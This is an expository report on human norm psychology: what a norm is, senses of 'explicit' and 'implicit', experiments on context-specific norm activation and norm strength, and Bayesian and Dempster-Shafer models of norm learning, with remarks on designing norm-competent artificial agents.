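# Human norm psychology as a model for combining explicit and implicit norms

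## What a norm is, and four senses of "explicit" and "implicit"

Norms are a group's shared rules about what its members should do, must not do and may do in particular situations. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) gives examples ranging from theft and broken promises to how loudly to talk and how close to stand to someone in conversation. Anthropologists find norms in all human cultures, though their content varies greatly. Norm psychology, a term Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich coined in 2006, is the study of how people learn, comply with and enforce norms.

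People can state some of their norms exactly and others hardly at all. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2023) contrasts "drive on the right", which legislators have written into law, with the proper amount of eye contact with a superior, an equal or a subordinate, which group members would find hard to spell out. Yet people follow the eye-contact norm and notice when somebody stares. Researchers often call these two kinds of norm "explicit" and "implicit", but the words have several meanings, and an account of how the two kinds work together has to separate those meanings.

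### Norms, preferences, habits and values

In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) define a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a context, provided that enough members of the community follow the instruction (prevalence) and enough of them demand this of one another (normative demand).

Both conditions come in degrees. A community may frown upon an action or forbid it outright, and it may suggest an action or require it. Prevalence and demand usually rise together, but not always. When norms change, people sometimes keep demanding what fewer and fewer of them do, and many people may follow a norm that nobody demands very strongly because following it benefits them. The instruction can be a prescription (what one should do), a prohibition (what one must not do) or a permission (what one may do).

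The definition does not include punishment. Violations often bring criticism, exclusion or worse, and some theorists include such sanctions in their definitions of a norm. Malle and colleagues disagree because a community might follow a norm so consistently that nobody ever had to punish anyone for breaking it.

Their coffee examples show that a norm differs from a common preference in what people demand of one another. Many coffee drinkers add milk, but nobody insists that the others do the same, so adding milk is only a common preference. Getting in line to order the coffee is a norm, because people expect it of one another. Frequency alone doesn't reveal this difference. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, so an observer who recorded only frequencies would have no reason to call standing in line a norm and eating ice cream a desire. It helps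 to know also that people wait even though everybody would rather have their ice cream at once, and that they chide a person who pushes in.

Collective habits, like preferences, are not norms, because nobody demands them. But a person can also follow a norm out of habit. Heyes gives the example of children in Victorian society, who may have learned to stand when an adult entered the room because adults rewarded them for it, and who after enough repetition stood by reflex. Standing was a norm, because the adults demanded it, but it is harder to say whether the children were complying with it. Malle and colleagues reserve "norm compliance" for someone who knows that others follow and demand the behaviour and who acts for that reason, and a reflex hardly meets that standard. Heyes counts behaviour as compliant when it fits what the group enforces and says about right conduct. The looser standard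 suits this report better, because the stricter one would exclude by definition some of the norms that people follow without thinking.

Values are broader than norms. Fairness, freedom and dignity bear on many actions across many contexts, whereas a norm is an instruction for a particular context. Fairness alone does not require queueing for coffee, since a lottery for the next cup would also be fair. Malle and Robbins similarly argue in *Modern Moral Psychology* that abstract moral principles can influence a decision, but that context-specific normative considerations still guide whether a given principle applies.

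Other definitions are in use. Schmidt and Rakoczy (2024), in *Normativity*, put more weight on a shared standard. People judge an action right or wrong by that standard, not by personal preference. The standard applies to anyone in equivalent circumstances, and it must be possible to violate it. They also treat norms as relative to context. Hitting someone, for example, is acceptable in a boxing match but not in daily life. All of this is consistent with the two conditions. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2025) reject conditions of this kind, and accounts that ground social norms in people's attitudes or practices. They describe norms as requirements grounded in "a social norming process". Heyes objects to defining norms as rules at all. It is clear what a written or spoken rule is, but unclear what a rule would be if it were not written, spoken or a sentence in the head. She prefers to start from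 three kinds of behaviour: compliance, enforcement and commentary (what people say about what one ought to do).

Her complaint also applies to the word "instruction" if it is read as a claim about what is in people's minds. But the word can instead refer to a pattern of behaviour that a community follows and demands, which an observer can check without knowing how any member's mind stores it. Read this way, the 2019 definition leaves the psychology open. It also avoids having to sort norms into moral and merely social ones, which Andrighetto and Vriens (2025), in *Norms*, consider difficult without first adopting a particular theory. They think that for most or all such norms, people who comply or refuse to comply are sensitive to what other members of the community believe about the norm.

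### Four distinctions under one pair of words

In Heyes's model of the mind, implicit processes are typically fast, automatic, associative, effortless and nonconscious, while explicit processes are typically slower, controlled, rule-based, effortful and conscious. These features may well tend to occur together, but they are distinct, and inferring the rest from one of them can be a mistake. Research on attitudes has had the same problem. *Implicit?* (Corneille and Hütter, 2020) found that some attitude researchers used "implicit" to mean automatic and others to mean associative, and that hybrid meanings were also in use. It recommended that the field stop using the word.

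For norms, four distinctions matter.

A norm is *codified* if somebody has written it down publicly, in a law, on a sign or in a policy. Which side of the road to drive on is codified almost everywhere, but norms can influence behaviour without being written down.

*Statability* is how precisely the people who follow a norm can state it as a rule. Almost anyone can say "don't stand too close to people", but a visitor from a place with different manners would not learn from that sentence where to stand. A reasonable test is whether a newcomer could follow the norm from the statement alone.

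*Storage* concerns how a mind or machine holds the norm. A rule representation is a discrete, sentence-like item with conditions and an instruction, such as "if the light is red, stop". A distributed representation spreads the norm across the strengths of many connections or across many learned values, each of which also contributes to other behaviour. Behaviour alone seldom shows which kind a person has, and cognitive scientists dispute how much of human norm-following depends on stored rules.

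*Application* concerns whether a person applies a norm automatically or deliberately on a given occasion. An automatic process is fast, takes little effort and runs without intention, while a deliberate process is slow, effortful and under conscious control. Dual-process theories of the mind start from this difference. The same person may apply a norm automatically one day and deliberately the next, when something unusual has happened.

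The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise lists automaticity and the format of mental representations as separate ways theories of normative cognition can differ. Someone could therefore propose that people store rules and apply them automatically, or that they store no rules but can still deliberate about what to do.

### Four cases

Four ordinary cases show how far the distinctions come apart.

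| Case | Codified? | Can its followers state it? | Likely storage | Usual application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An experienced driver stops at a red light | Yes, in traffic law | Yes | A rule, probably with a habit beside it | Automatic |
| Staff follow a new office policy | Yes, in the policy | Yes | A rule | Deliberate |
| A person keeps a distance from a stranger | No | Only roughly | Probably distributed | Automatic |
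| An English speaker puts adjectives in order | Yes, in grammar books | Mostly not | Disputed | Automatic |

The driver at the red light once learned the rule from an instructor or a handbook and can still recite it. After years of practice, the driver brakes without pausing a conversation. If "explicit" meant both statable and deliberate, this norm would be explicit and implicit at once, because the driver can state it but follows it without deliberating. It is an open question whether the driver's mind still applies the original rule, only quickly, or whether a habit has replaced it in driving while the rule remains in memory for other purposes, such as teaching a teenager to drive.

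Suppose next that an office manager e-mails staff to say they must book a desk by noon on the day before they come in. On the first morning this is a codified instruction but not yet a norm, since nobody has followed it and perhaps only the manager demands it. A few weeks later it is a norm, because most of the staff comply and grumble at those who do not. People still have to remember the rule, check the time and make the booking. They have little experience of booking desks from which to form a habit, so a stored rule is the natural explanation of what they do. The red-light rule and the office policy are both codified and can both be stated, but people apply them differently.

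No statute fixes how far to stand from a stranger. People adjust the distance without thinking about it, and few could give a figure or say how it changes in a lift, at a party or at a cash machine. Distributed storage seems likely here because years of small social reactions could have shaped the behaviour without leaving a separate item in memory, though the behaviour does not prove this. People can still start to apply the norm deliberately. Someone who has moved abroad and sees people step back may pay close attention to the distance for a while and copy the locals on purpose, without becoming any better able to say what the right distance is.

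A norm can be codified even when the people who follow it cannot state it. English speakers say "a lovely little old French clock", and "a French old little lovely clock" sounds wrong to them. This norm is mild, and teachers and editors correct mistakes more than friends do. Grammar books and courses for foreign learners set out the order, but most native speakers have never read those pages and could not reproduce them. People can also easily state a norm that is not written down where they follow it, as when customers queue for coffee in a shop that has never put up a sign about it.

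Adjective order also shows why statability and storage need separate names. Noam Chomsky claimed that speakers have tacit knowledge of their language's grammar, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* describes this claim and the philosophical debate it provoked. If something like this is true of adjective order, a speaker's mind may contain a rule that the speaker cannot state. Otherwise, the order may be stored as many learned associations between words. In both cases, the speaker sounds the same and is equally unable to tell a foreign student the rule.

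From here on, this report uses "explicit" and "implicit" only to describe whether the people who follow a norm can state it. It refers to codification, storage and application by name. An explicit norm is one that people can state precisely as a rule. An implicit norm guides their behaviour and judgement although they cannot state it precisely. The red-light norm is therefore explicit even for a driver who brakes without thinking. The order of adjectives is implicit for most native speakers and explicit for a student who has memorised it.

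### Norms in machines

The same distinctions apply to artificial agents. Engineers have several tools for giving norms to a machine, including two logics that represent norms as rules. Deontic logic has symbols for obligation, prohibition and permission. Malle and colleagues suggest writing a norm as D(A, C), where the operator D takes a value from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (permitted) to 1 (prescribed) for an action A in a context C, so the formula can express degrees of demand. Temporal logic adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", which let a designer write norms about a whole course of events, such as "do not leave the patient's room until the patient has sat down".

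In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and adjusts its estimate of how good each action is in each situation. A norm learned this way usually exists only in those estimates. Malle and colleagues object that such an agent may behave properly but be unable to express what it has learned or to recognise that two norms conflict.

A language model is a large network of adjustable connections that engineers train to predict the next piece of text in a vast body of writing. It stores what it learns about norms in the strengths of those connections, but it can still write out rules on request and take written rules as input. In machines too, then, how a norm is stored doesn't determine whether it can be put into words.

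Malle and colleagues conclude that the safest course is a "hybrid" approach, in which designers give an agent a starting set of legal, moral and social norms and the agent then learns new ones and updates the old. They use "hybrid" to describe where the norms come from. Here, a hybrid architecture means one that stores some norms as rules and others as distributed representations, and has a way to bring them together. The two ideas overlap but are not the same, since some algorithms learn norms from observed behaviour and store them as explicit formulas.

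People are the obvious precedent for such a design, because they follow both norms they can state and norms they cannot. They may be evidence for a hybrid architecture, because stated rules and unstated know-how each do things the other cannot. Or they may be evidence that explicit rules can do little on their own, because a stated rule is a rough summary, useful only to people who already know when it applies but cannot say how they know. Even if we knew which was true of people, we would still have to argue that it applies to machines, which need not share the limits of memory, attention and speed under which human minds developed.

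## Norms stored by context

Before following a norm, a person has to know that it applies. *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) describes someone whose phone rings in a library. The person answers by whispering "hold on", walks out and takes the call in a normal voice. Several norms seem to have come to mind at once: answer when someone calls you, don't talk on the phone in a library, and a brief whisper is acceptable there. On a jogging path, the library norms would have been useless, and the person would probably not have thought of them.

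In *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2017) proposed that the mind stores norms by context, so that entering a library makes the library's norms available and leaves most others inactive. They and various co-authors later developed the idea in formulas and experiments, and the most directly relevant studies are their own.

### A network of norms

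In 2019 Malle and colleagues described a person's norms as a network. Each node is an instruction to act, with a number for how strongly the community demands it. A link between two nodes represents the probability that both become active in the same context. "Be quiet" and "return your books" would have a strong link because both become active in libraries, while "be quiet" and "put on sunscreen" would have almost none.

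The norms for a context also have a core and a periphery. Core norms are those that most people share or that matter most. The researchers drew such a network from the prescriptions people listed for a picture of a library, with larger circles for norms that more people mentioned. They expect the whole network to be a "small world", in which each norm links to only a few others and norms form tight clusters, yet a short chain of links connects any two clusters.

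Memory for word meanings also has this small-world structure, but a norm network could not simply use the same links, because things closely related in meaning can have different norms. For example, people are supposed to eat at tables and sit on chairs.

The network belongs to an individual, so it can contain mistakes. A person may believe that others in their community follow a norm and demand that it be followed, when they do neither. The 2017 chapter calls this an illusory norm and notes that the belief can still guide the person's behavior.

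The researchers offer two models of how a context activates its norms. In the first, a person gathers features of the surroundings until one context is likely enough, and the mind then activates that context's whole set of norms. These features can include the room, the time of day, the kind of event, and who is present and in what role. No single feature is required, since a library without a front desk is still a library. In the second model, each feature triggers its own norms, and the person never decides what the context is. A chair triggers some norms, somebody else's phone triggers others, and a person giving a speech triggers others again. The right set of norms comes together because the features of a context, such as a lecture, usually occur together.

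The two models make different predictions about a café lined with bookshelves. If customers first recognise a café and then activate café norms, the shelves should make no difference to how loudly they talk. If shelves trigger quietness by themselves, customers should lower their voices a little. The models can also be combined. A few salient objects might activate a few norms, those norms might suggest a context, and people might then look for further features that confirm it or rule it out.

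Malle and his co-authors cite *The Silence of the Library*, a 2003 paper by Henk Aarts and Ap Dijksterhuis, as evidence that places can activate norms. They take it to show that the sight of a library triggers the norm of being quiet, even with nobody else around. The claim should not rest on that one paper unless other laboratories can reproduce the effect. Even then, the effect would not decide between the two models, because anyone who sees a library also sees its shelves.

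### What a scene brings to mind

In *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) tried to measure activation with two experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Both experiments used photographs of the same eight scenes: a library, a boardroom, a beach, a cave, a restaurant, a public restroom, a jogging path and a vegetable harvest.

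In the generation study, 119 people each saw four of the scenes. They first read a sentence giving them a role to imagine themselves in, because a waiter and a customer follow different norms in the same restaurant. They then had up to 60 seconds to type as many things as they could that they were supposed to do, allowed to do or not allowed to do there, depending on their group.

The researchers took the ten most common answers for each scene and counted how many appeared in no other scene's top ten. Of the 80 prescriptions, 87.5% were unique to one scene, compared with 48.8% of the prohibitions. People also agreed more about prescriptions. On average, 37% of participants typed each top-ten prescription, compared with 27% for each top-ten prohibition. More widely shared answers tended to come earlier in people's lists, as expected if a context activates its core norms first, but the correlation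 was modest (r = -0.26).

To check whether people were only typing whatever the picture made them think of, the team ran a larger version with 120 people for each type of norm, and asked other participants what came to mind or what they would want to do in the scene. For the restaurant, only one of the ten most common prescriptions matched any of the ten most common associations. What people wanted to do overlapped with what they thought they should do, but the two lists clearly differed. The larger version also reproduced the differences between prescriptions and prohibitions, though the paper only summarizes it.

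The recognition study started with 360 new participants. Each again saw four scenes, with 14 actions shown one at a time per scene, and pressed a key to answer yes or no. One group judged whether they were supposed to do the action in that scene, another whether they were allowed to, and a third whether it was forbidden. Seven of the actions were "local", meaning they were among the most common answers for that scene in the generation study. The other seven were "nonlocal", common answers for other scenes.

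| Result | Prescriptions | Permissions | Prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms typed per scene | 6.37 | 7.03 | 4.95 |
| Top-ten norms unique to one scene | 87.5% | 82.5% | 48.8% |
| Yes answers, local actions | 95% | 98% | 83% |
| Yes answers, nonlocal actions | 51% | 65% | 68% |
| Time to say yes, local actions | 1,087 ms | 1,095 ms | 1,522 ms |
| Time to say yes, nonlocal actions | 1,330 ms | 1,318 ms | 1,374 ms |

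Psychologists often use a figure called d′ ("d-prime") to measure how well people tell two kinds of item apart. They convert the rate of yes answers for each kind into a score on the normal curve and subtract one score from the other, so 0 means that people cannot tell the two apart. For prescriptions, rates of 95% and 51% convert to about 1.64 and 0.03, a difference of 1.6. For prohibitions, 83% and 68% give a difference of about 0.5. The researchers calculated d′ for each participant and then averaged the results, obtaining 1.44 for prescriptions and 0.50 for prohibitions.

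People clearly connect norms with places, but less tightly than the 87.5% figure suggests. Participants accepted about half of the nonlocal prescriptions. A norm that nobody lists for a scene may still hold there, because people asked what one is supposed to do "here" tend to mention what sets the place apart. For a library, they type "read" and leave out "wear shoes". The percentage is therefore much better evidence of which norms people find distinctive of a scene than of where those norms stop applying.

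The measured context specificity also depends on how many of the top prescriptions one counts for each scene. When the group counted only the top seven, 95% were unique. The choice of scenes matters too, since a cave and a boardroom have little in common. Malle and colleagues accept that eight kinds of eating place would have shown less context specificity, although even a formal and an informal restaurant differ in some of their norms.

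The three papers that report these results seem to draw on largely the same data, so the results should be counted only once. The 2017 paper by Sarathy and colleagues reports a recognition experiment with the same number of participants, the same questions and apparently the same eight scenes. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) again gives 87.5% for prescriptions, with 46% for prohibitions. The only finished replication among them is the larger version of the generation study, and it comes from the same team.

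### Why prohibitions are slower

Before running the experiments, the team had two opposite predictions about prohibitions. People often give bad things more weight than good ones, which could make prohibitions easier to call to mind. But people use prescriptions to decide what to do when they arrive somewhere, so it helps to have those ready. A prohibition only rules out an action, and countless actions are prohibited on a beach. Visitors don't need to think about murder, for example, but they might consider nudity, because some beaches allow it. The team therefore suggested that a context does not activate its prohibitions in advance, and that people retrieve a prohibition from memory once they consider the action or someone else mentions it.

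The recognition times for prescriptions and permissions fit this suggestion. If a picture of a library immediately activates "read", a participant who then sees the word "reading" only has to match the two, and should recognize it faster than an action from another scene. Participants recognized local actions 243 milliseconds faster for prescriptions and 223 milliseconds faster for permissions, but 148 milliseconds slower for prohibitions. The researchers could not explain this reversal and thought it might be due to chance. In a further study with new scenes, which was still under way when they published, participants took equally long to recognize local actions and actions from other scenes.

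Wording may account for some of the slowness. People took about 100 milliseconds longer to answer the question with "not allowed" than the one with "forbidden", and "forbidden" is itself negative, since answering yes means affirming that one may not do something. But this difficulty should slow answers about local and nonlocal actions alike, so it would not remove the advantage of local actions.

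The overlap between scenes is a more serious problem. About half of the top prohibitions also appeared in other scenes' lists, so some of the "nonlocal" prohibitions also hold in the scene where participants saw them. If a library and a boardroom both activated "no shouting" as soon as people saw them, participants would recognise it equally quickly in either place. The advantage of local actions would then vanish even though the scenes had activated their prohibitions immediately.

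The researchers considered a version of this worry and replied that people struggle to tell local from nonlocal prohibitions, citing the low d′. But d′ counts every yes to a nonlocal action as an error, even when the yes is correct. Overlap and awkward wording could produce much of the pattern. The researchers' explanation is plausible, but a better test would use prohibitions that clearly belong to a single scene, such as writing in the books in a library. It would also include dangerous places, where the researchers say prohibitions may come to mind more readily.

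### How strongly a norm binds

A context can activate conflicting norms, and people then need a way to choose between them. They could choose by strength, which the formula D(A, C) expresses on a scale from 0 (prohibited) to 1 (prescribed). Most formal work on norms has used only the categories of prescription, permission and prohibition, which cannot express that pushing a passenger to the ground on a train is worse than talking on the phone there.

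In *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* (2020), Malle examined whether people share such gradations by studying the words they use to teach each other norms. In the first of four studies, 120 people ranked either 23 words for prescriptions or 23 words for prohibitions by strength. An average person's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.60 for prescriptions and 0.76 for prohibitions, whereas the order would have been more or less random if words like "expected", "called for" and "required" were only synonyms.

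In the second study, people rated the words from 1 to 10 instead of ranking them, and different groups rated two overlapping sets of words. The average ratings correlated with the earlier rankings at 0.98. Words that appeared in both sets received nearly the same rating in each, so their strength did not depend much on the words around them. Participants in the third study were told that they were newcomers learning a community's norms, and the fourth study combined ranking with rating. Malle ended with five clearly separate levels of prescription, from *suggested* through *encouraged*, *called for* and *expected* to *required*, and five of prohibition, from *frowned upon* through *objectionable*, *unacceptable* and *barred* to *forbidden*.

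English speakers evidently agree about how strong these words are. It is less certain that each norm in a person's memory has a matching strength, because nobody in the four studies judged an actual norm. Malle replies that several different sets of words produced the same four or five levels, which suggests that the levels are more than an accident of vocabulary. That is a fair point about the concepts people share, but people may not consult a stored strength when they decide what to do in a boardroom. It is also not known whether the steps are equal, so that moving from *suggested* to *encouraged* adds as much demand as moving from *encouraged* to *called for*.

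If norms do carry strengths, these could settle conflicts between norms. In their 2019 paper, Malle and colleagues propose that an agent whose every option breaks some norm should choose the option with the least total violation, where breaking a stronger norm counts for more. In the library example, answering a call might have the value 0.7, a mild prescription, and talking on the phone in a library 0.1, a strong prohibition. One simple measure of strength is the distance from the neutral value of 0.5. By that measure, ignoring the call breaks a norm of strength 0.2 and taking it at the desk breaks one of strength 0.4, so a person with no other choice should let it ring.

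The person in the example chose a better option by whispering "hold on" and leaving. This had almost no downside, because the caller got an answer and the library permits a brief whisper. We can use the numbers to rank this option above the other two, but not to come up with it. Somebody has to think of walking out and know that two whispered words don't count as a conversation.

### How sure a learner can be

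How strongly a community demands something is one matter, and how sure a newcomer can be that the norm exists is another. A first-time visitor may be certain that a library mildly discourages eating and have no idea whether it forbids phones. Sarathy and colleagues represent this second quantity with Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical method for combining evidence that can leave some of the evidence uncommitted. They write a norm as

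[α, β] :: C ⇒ D(A)

where C is the context, A is the action and D marks the action as obligatory, forbidden or permitted. The lower number, α, is called *belief* and measures the evidence that supports the norm. The upper number, β, is called *plausibility* and equals 1 minus the evidence against the norm. The gap between them is the evidence that counts neither way.

In the paper's example, an agent's norm that one must be quiet in a library has the interval [0.9, 1]. The agent is much less sure that talking is forbidden there, so that norm has the interval [0.3, 0.6]. If the agent has no evidence about a norm, the interval is [0, 1]. A single probability could not show this lack of evidence, because 0.5 might mean either that the agent knows nothing or that it has watched a thousand people divide evenly.

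The learning method starts from [0, 1] and takes in one source at a time. A source can be a visitor, a librarian or a sign on the wall, and somebody who sits reading counts as endorsing the norm that reading is permitted. After each source, the learner moves both ends of the interval:

new α = p₁ × old α + p₂ × (belief given the new source)

new β = p₁ × old β + p₂ × (plausibility given the new source)

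The weight p₁ belongs to what the learner already knows and p₂ to the new source. In a companion paper, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, specify that the two weights add up to 1. For the terms in brackets, the method uses a rule for conditional belief. Writing N for the norm and d for the source's answers, the first of them is

Bel(N | d) = Bel(N and d) / [Bel(N and d) + Pl(d without N)]

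If the source says yes to the norm, no part of d lies outside N, so the second term in the denominator is zero and the fraction equals 1. If the source says no, the numerator is zero, so the fraction is also zero. The same holds for plausibility, so both updates use 1 for a clear yes and 0 for a clear no.

Suppose a learner with p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1 is learning whether people may talk in a library. Two people tell it yes and a third tells it no.

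| Source | New α | New β | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First says yes | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1 | 0.9 |
| Second says yes | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1 | 0.81 |
| Third says no | 0.9 × 0.19 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.171 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 | 0.729 |

The interval narrows by a tenth with every source, whatever the source says, so disagreement moves it up or down but does not widen it. The companion paper's results show the same pattern. All the participants said that reading was permitted in the library, and the learner's interval for reading was [0.63, 1.0]. Only 42% said the same of talking, and the interval for talking was [0.27, 0.64]. Both intervals are 0.37 wide. The order of the answers also matters when the weights stay fixed, because later sources count for more. If the no had come first, the learner would have finished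 with [0.19, 0.919].

For their main test, Sarathy and colleagues gave the learner yes-or-no answers from 30 people about six actions in the library and from 30 people about six actions on the jogging path. Four of the actions were the same in both places, including running, which people accept on a jogging path but not in a library. The learner's intervals converged on the real proportions for each place separately. This shows that the notation can represent the same action as having a different status in each context, but the task was easy because the researchers labeled each answer with its context.

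In the companion paper, Sarathy and colleagues compared two simulated learners that moved from a library into a boardroom and observed what people did. The first always knew which room it was in. The second became unsure near the doorway, so it counted what it saw there as evidence about both rooms. Among the human participants, 91% had said that walking was permitted in the library. The first learner's interval for this norm was [0.57, 0.94], and the second's was [0.45, 0.67].

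The second interval is narrower and does not contain the true figure. This learner counted the same observations twice, and so had more evidence for each place and became more confident but less accurate. Anyone who stores norms by context runs this risk, because mistaking one place for another leads to mistakes about what is allowed there. How people usually avoid this is unknown. Malle and colleagues call the problem of what a context is, and what makes two contexts different, one of the thorniest in cognitive science.

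The method learns from people's answers, and simply counting the share of yes answers in each place would recover the same proportions. None of this therefore shows that people keep two numbers for every norm. The advantage of the intervals is that they let a designer express things such as ignorance and differences in how reliable sources are.

### Evidence for the links

The experiments support the claim that context affects which norms come to mind, but they give much less support to the proposed network of norm representations. In the 2021 paper, the researchers say their only direct evidence of how these representations are organised is the modest correlation between how widely people share a norm and how early they type it.

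The network drawn from people's answers about the library does not provide that evidence either. It combines lists from many participants, so two norms can be close together because many people mentioned both. Their closeness reflects something about a community's shared view of libraries, but it does not show that activating one norm in a particular person's memory makes the other more available.

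The second activation model makes the links look even less certain. If shelves trigger "be quiet" and the front desk triggers "check out your books", the two norms will become active together in almost every library, because almost every library has both shelves and a front desk. A researcher who recorded co-activation would draw a link between the norms, even though the mind would need no connection between them. The 2021 paper raises this possibility and leaves it open.

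To test whether norms are linked directly or only through the scene they share, an experimenter would have to keep the scene fixed and vary the norms. Everyone might look at the same library while some participants first judge "return your books" and others first judge a norm from a different cluster. If the first group then recognised "be quiet" faster, the two library norms would seem to be linked directly. If the groups did not differ, the scene's features would be enough to explain why the norms occur together.

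The methods also limit which norms the studies could find. A participant can type "be quiet" in a few seconds but could hardly type how quiet to be, or how long one may look at a colleague across a boardroom table. The recognition study has the same limitation because it presented actions as short phrases taken from the typed answers. Both studies therefore concern norms that people can put into words, at least roughly. They don't show whether implicit norms depend on context in the same way, or whether implicit prescriptions also come to mind faster than implicit prohibitions.

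For the same reason, the nodes are as uncertain as the links. Participants produced separate phrases because the task required them to. Someone who stores each norm as a discrete item in memory could do this, but so could someone whose knowledge of libraries is a distributed representation that they put into words only when asked.

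## Whether the mind stores norms as rules

*A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (Sripada and Stich, 2012; first published as a chapter in 2006) sets out the best-known theory that the mind stores a list of norms. According to Heyes, most researchers who believe that people inherit a special psychology for norms still work within this theory.

### A database of norms

The theory proposes two innate mechanisms, one that acquires norms and one that puts them to use. When a child moves to a town where people take off their shoes indoors, for example, the acquisition mechanism first detects behaviour that suggests a norm, such as someone scolding a guest for wearing boots. It then infers what the norm requires and passes this to the second mechanism. This happens automatically, and people can't start or stop it, although the acquisition mechanism may gradually shut down after adolescence.

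The other mechanism stores the norm in what Sripada and Stich call a norm database. From then on it makes the child want to take off her shoes, detects when other people keep theirs on, and makes her want to punish them. Both motives are intrinsic, meaning people have them even when they stand to gain nothing.

As evidence, Sripada and Stich describe an experiment in which Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had 240 people play a game in groups of four. Each player received 20 units of money per round and could keep them or invest them, and every unit invested paid 0.4 units to each of the four players. If everybody invested everything, each got 32 units, but a player who invested nothing while the other three invested everything got 44. After each round, players could pay one unit to take three away from someone else. The groups changed every round and the players were anonymous, so punishing a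 free-rider brought the punisher no later benefit. Even so, 84.3% of players punished somebody at least once.

Heyes replies that an experimenter is always watching in such games, and that in everyday life bystanders seldom accept a loss to punish strangers. This dispute hardly matters to the question of how the mind stores norms, because people could want to punish free-riders whether their minds held the sentence "contribute your share" or only memories of particular free-riders.

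Sripada and Stich call the mind's store of norms a "database", but they leave its format open. Many philosophers and psychologists assume that the mind stores norms in something like sentences. Sripada and Stich are attracted to an alternative in which it stores exemplars, which are representations of concrete cases such as hitting a defenceless child or keeping a deathbed promise. A person would then judge a new action by how closely it resembles the stored cases. Recent events may make some exemplars come to mind more easily, which would explain why a person can judge the same case differently on different days. Sripada and Stich also suggest that people might use exemplars for quick everyday judgements and general rules when they have time to reflect. They call this speculation and add that research on the question has barely begun.

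### Inferring a rule from a few violations

Shaun Nichols and his colleagues have studied how people infer rules from examples. They began with the fact that many norms forbid people to cause an outcome but not to allow it. A norm against littering forbids park visitors to drop wrappers, but it usually doesn't require them to pick up every wrapper they see. A rule is *act-based* if it forbids only producing an outcome, and *consequence-based* if it also forbids allowing it.

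In the experiments, participants saw examples of people breaking a rule and then judged new cases. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the work, when every example showed someone doing something that caused a certain outcome, participants extended the rule to other actions with other outcomes, but not to people who merely failed to prevent an outcome.

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, explain this without appealing to emotion or to an innate moral grammar. They use the *size principle*, which statisticians and psychologists have also applied to how children learn words. When two hypotheses both fit all the examples, the learner should prefer the one that covers fewer cases. For a set D of n examples and a hypothesis h that covers |h| cases, the likelihood is

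P(D | h) = (1 / |h|)ⁿ

*When in Rome, do as Bayesians do* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2020) illustrates this with a die that has either four sides or ten. Somebody rolls it eight times and gets 1, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 4, 1. The probability of that sequence is (1/4)⁸ with four sides and (1/10)⁸ with ten, so it is about 1,500 times as likely with four.

The littering norm works the same way. Suppose a newcomer to the park can think of four ways to put litter on the ground and four ways to leave it there, such as walking past a bottle. An act-based rule then has four possible violations and a consequence-based rule has eight. The newcomer sees a warden scold several people, all of whom had dropped litter.

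| People scolded | Likelihood under the act-based rule | Likelihood under the consequence-based rule | Probability of the act-based rule, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 67% |
| 2 | 1/16 | 1/64 | 80% |
| 3 | 1/64 | 1/512 | 89% |

The newcomer is learning from the fact that the warden has not scolded anybody for walking past a bottle, which should have happened by now if the broader rule were in force. This reasoning assumes that the examples are a random sample of all violations. If wardens are much more likely to notice people who drop litter than people who walk past it, the newcomer can learn very little about which rule is in force from three scoldings.

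In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) report that participants inferred an act-based rule from a single violation. In the park, one scolding only doubles the odds of the act-based rule over the other, so people who infer it after one example probably favoured it beforehand. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn this bias by forming an *overhypothesis*, a generalisation about what rules are usually like, because most of the rules they have learned were act-based. If experience has made a newcomer think act-based rules four times as likely from the start, one scolding raises the odds to eight to one. An innate bias of the same strength would give the same result, so a better test would compare people who grew up with different kinds of rules.

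The odds also depend on assuming that there are four ways to leave litter lying. Forty would be an equally reasonable count, and it would make one scolding strong evidence. Partington and colleagues avoided this difficulty by asking whom a rule applies to, because people are easy to count.

The researchers showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants from two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35% of each group wore, for example, a ribbon. A video then picked out four ribbon-wearers from one group and labelled each one "This is against the rule." The rule could ban ribbons for everybody or only for that group. The researchers varied the group's share of the population, and in one version it was the only group on the island. Participants then judged whether other individuals were breaking the rule.

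If the group is a fifth of the population, the four examples are 5⁴ = 625 times as likely under a rule for that group alone as under a general rule. The table compares participants' answers with the formula's results for a learner who starts with no preference.

| Group's share of the island | Probability of a general rule, by the formula | Judgements that applied the rule outside the group |
|---|---|---|
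| 20% | 0.2% | 28% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% |
| 100% | 50% | 71% |

Participants' answers changed in the same direction as the formula's, but much less steeply. They also leaned towards general rules throughout, which the researchers attribute to a prior expectation that rules apply broadly. But no single prior expectation fits all four rows. To reach 28% in the top row, a learner would have to start out thinking a general rule about 240 times as likely as a narrow one, while a little over two to one is enough in the bottom two rows. People may differ widely in what they expect, or some may have ignored the proportions.

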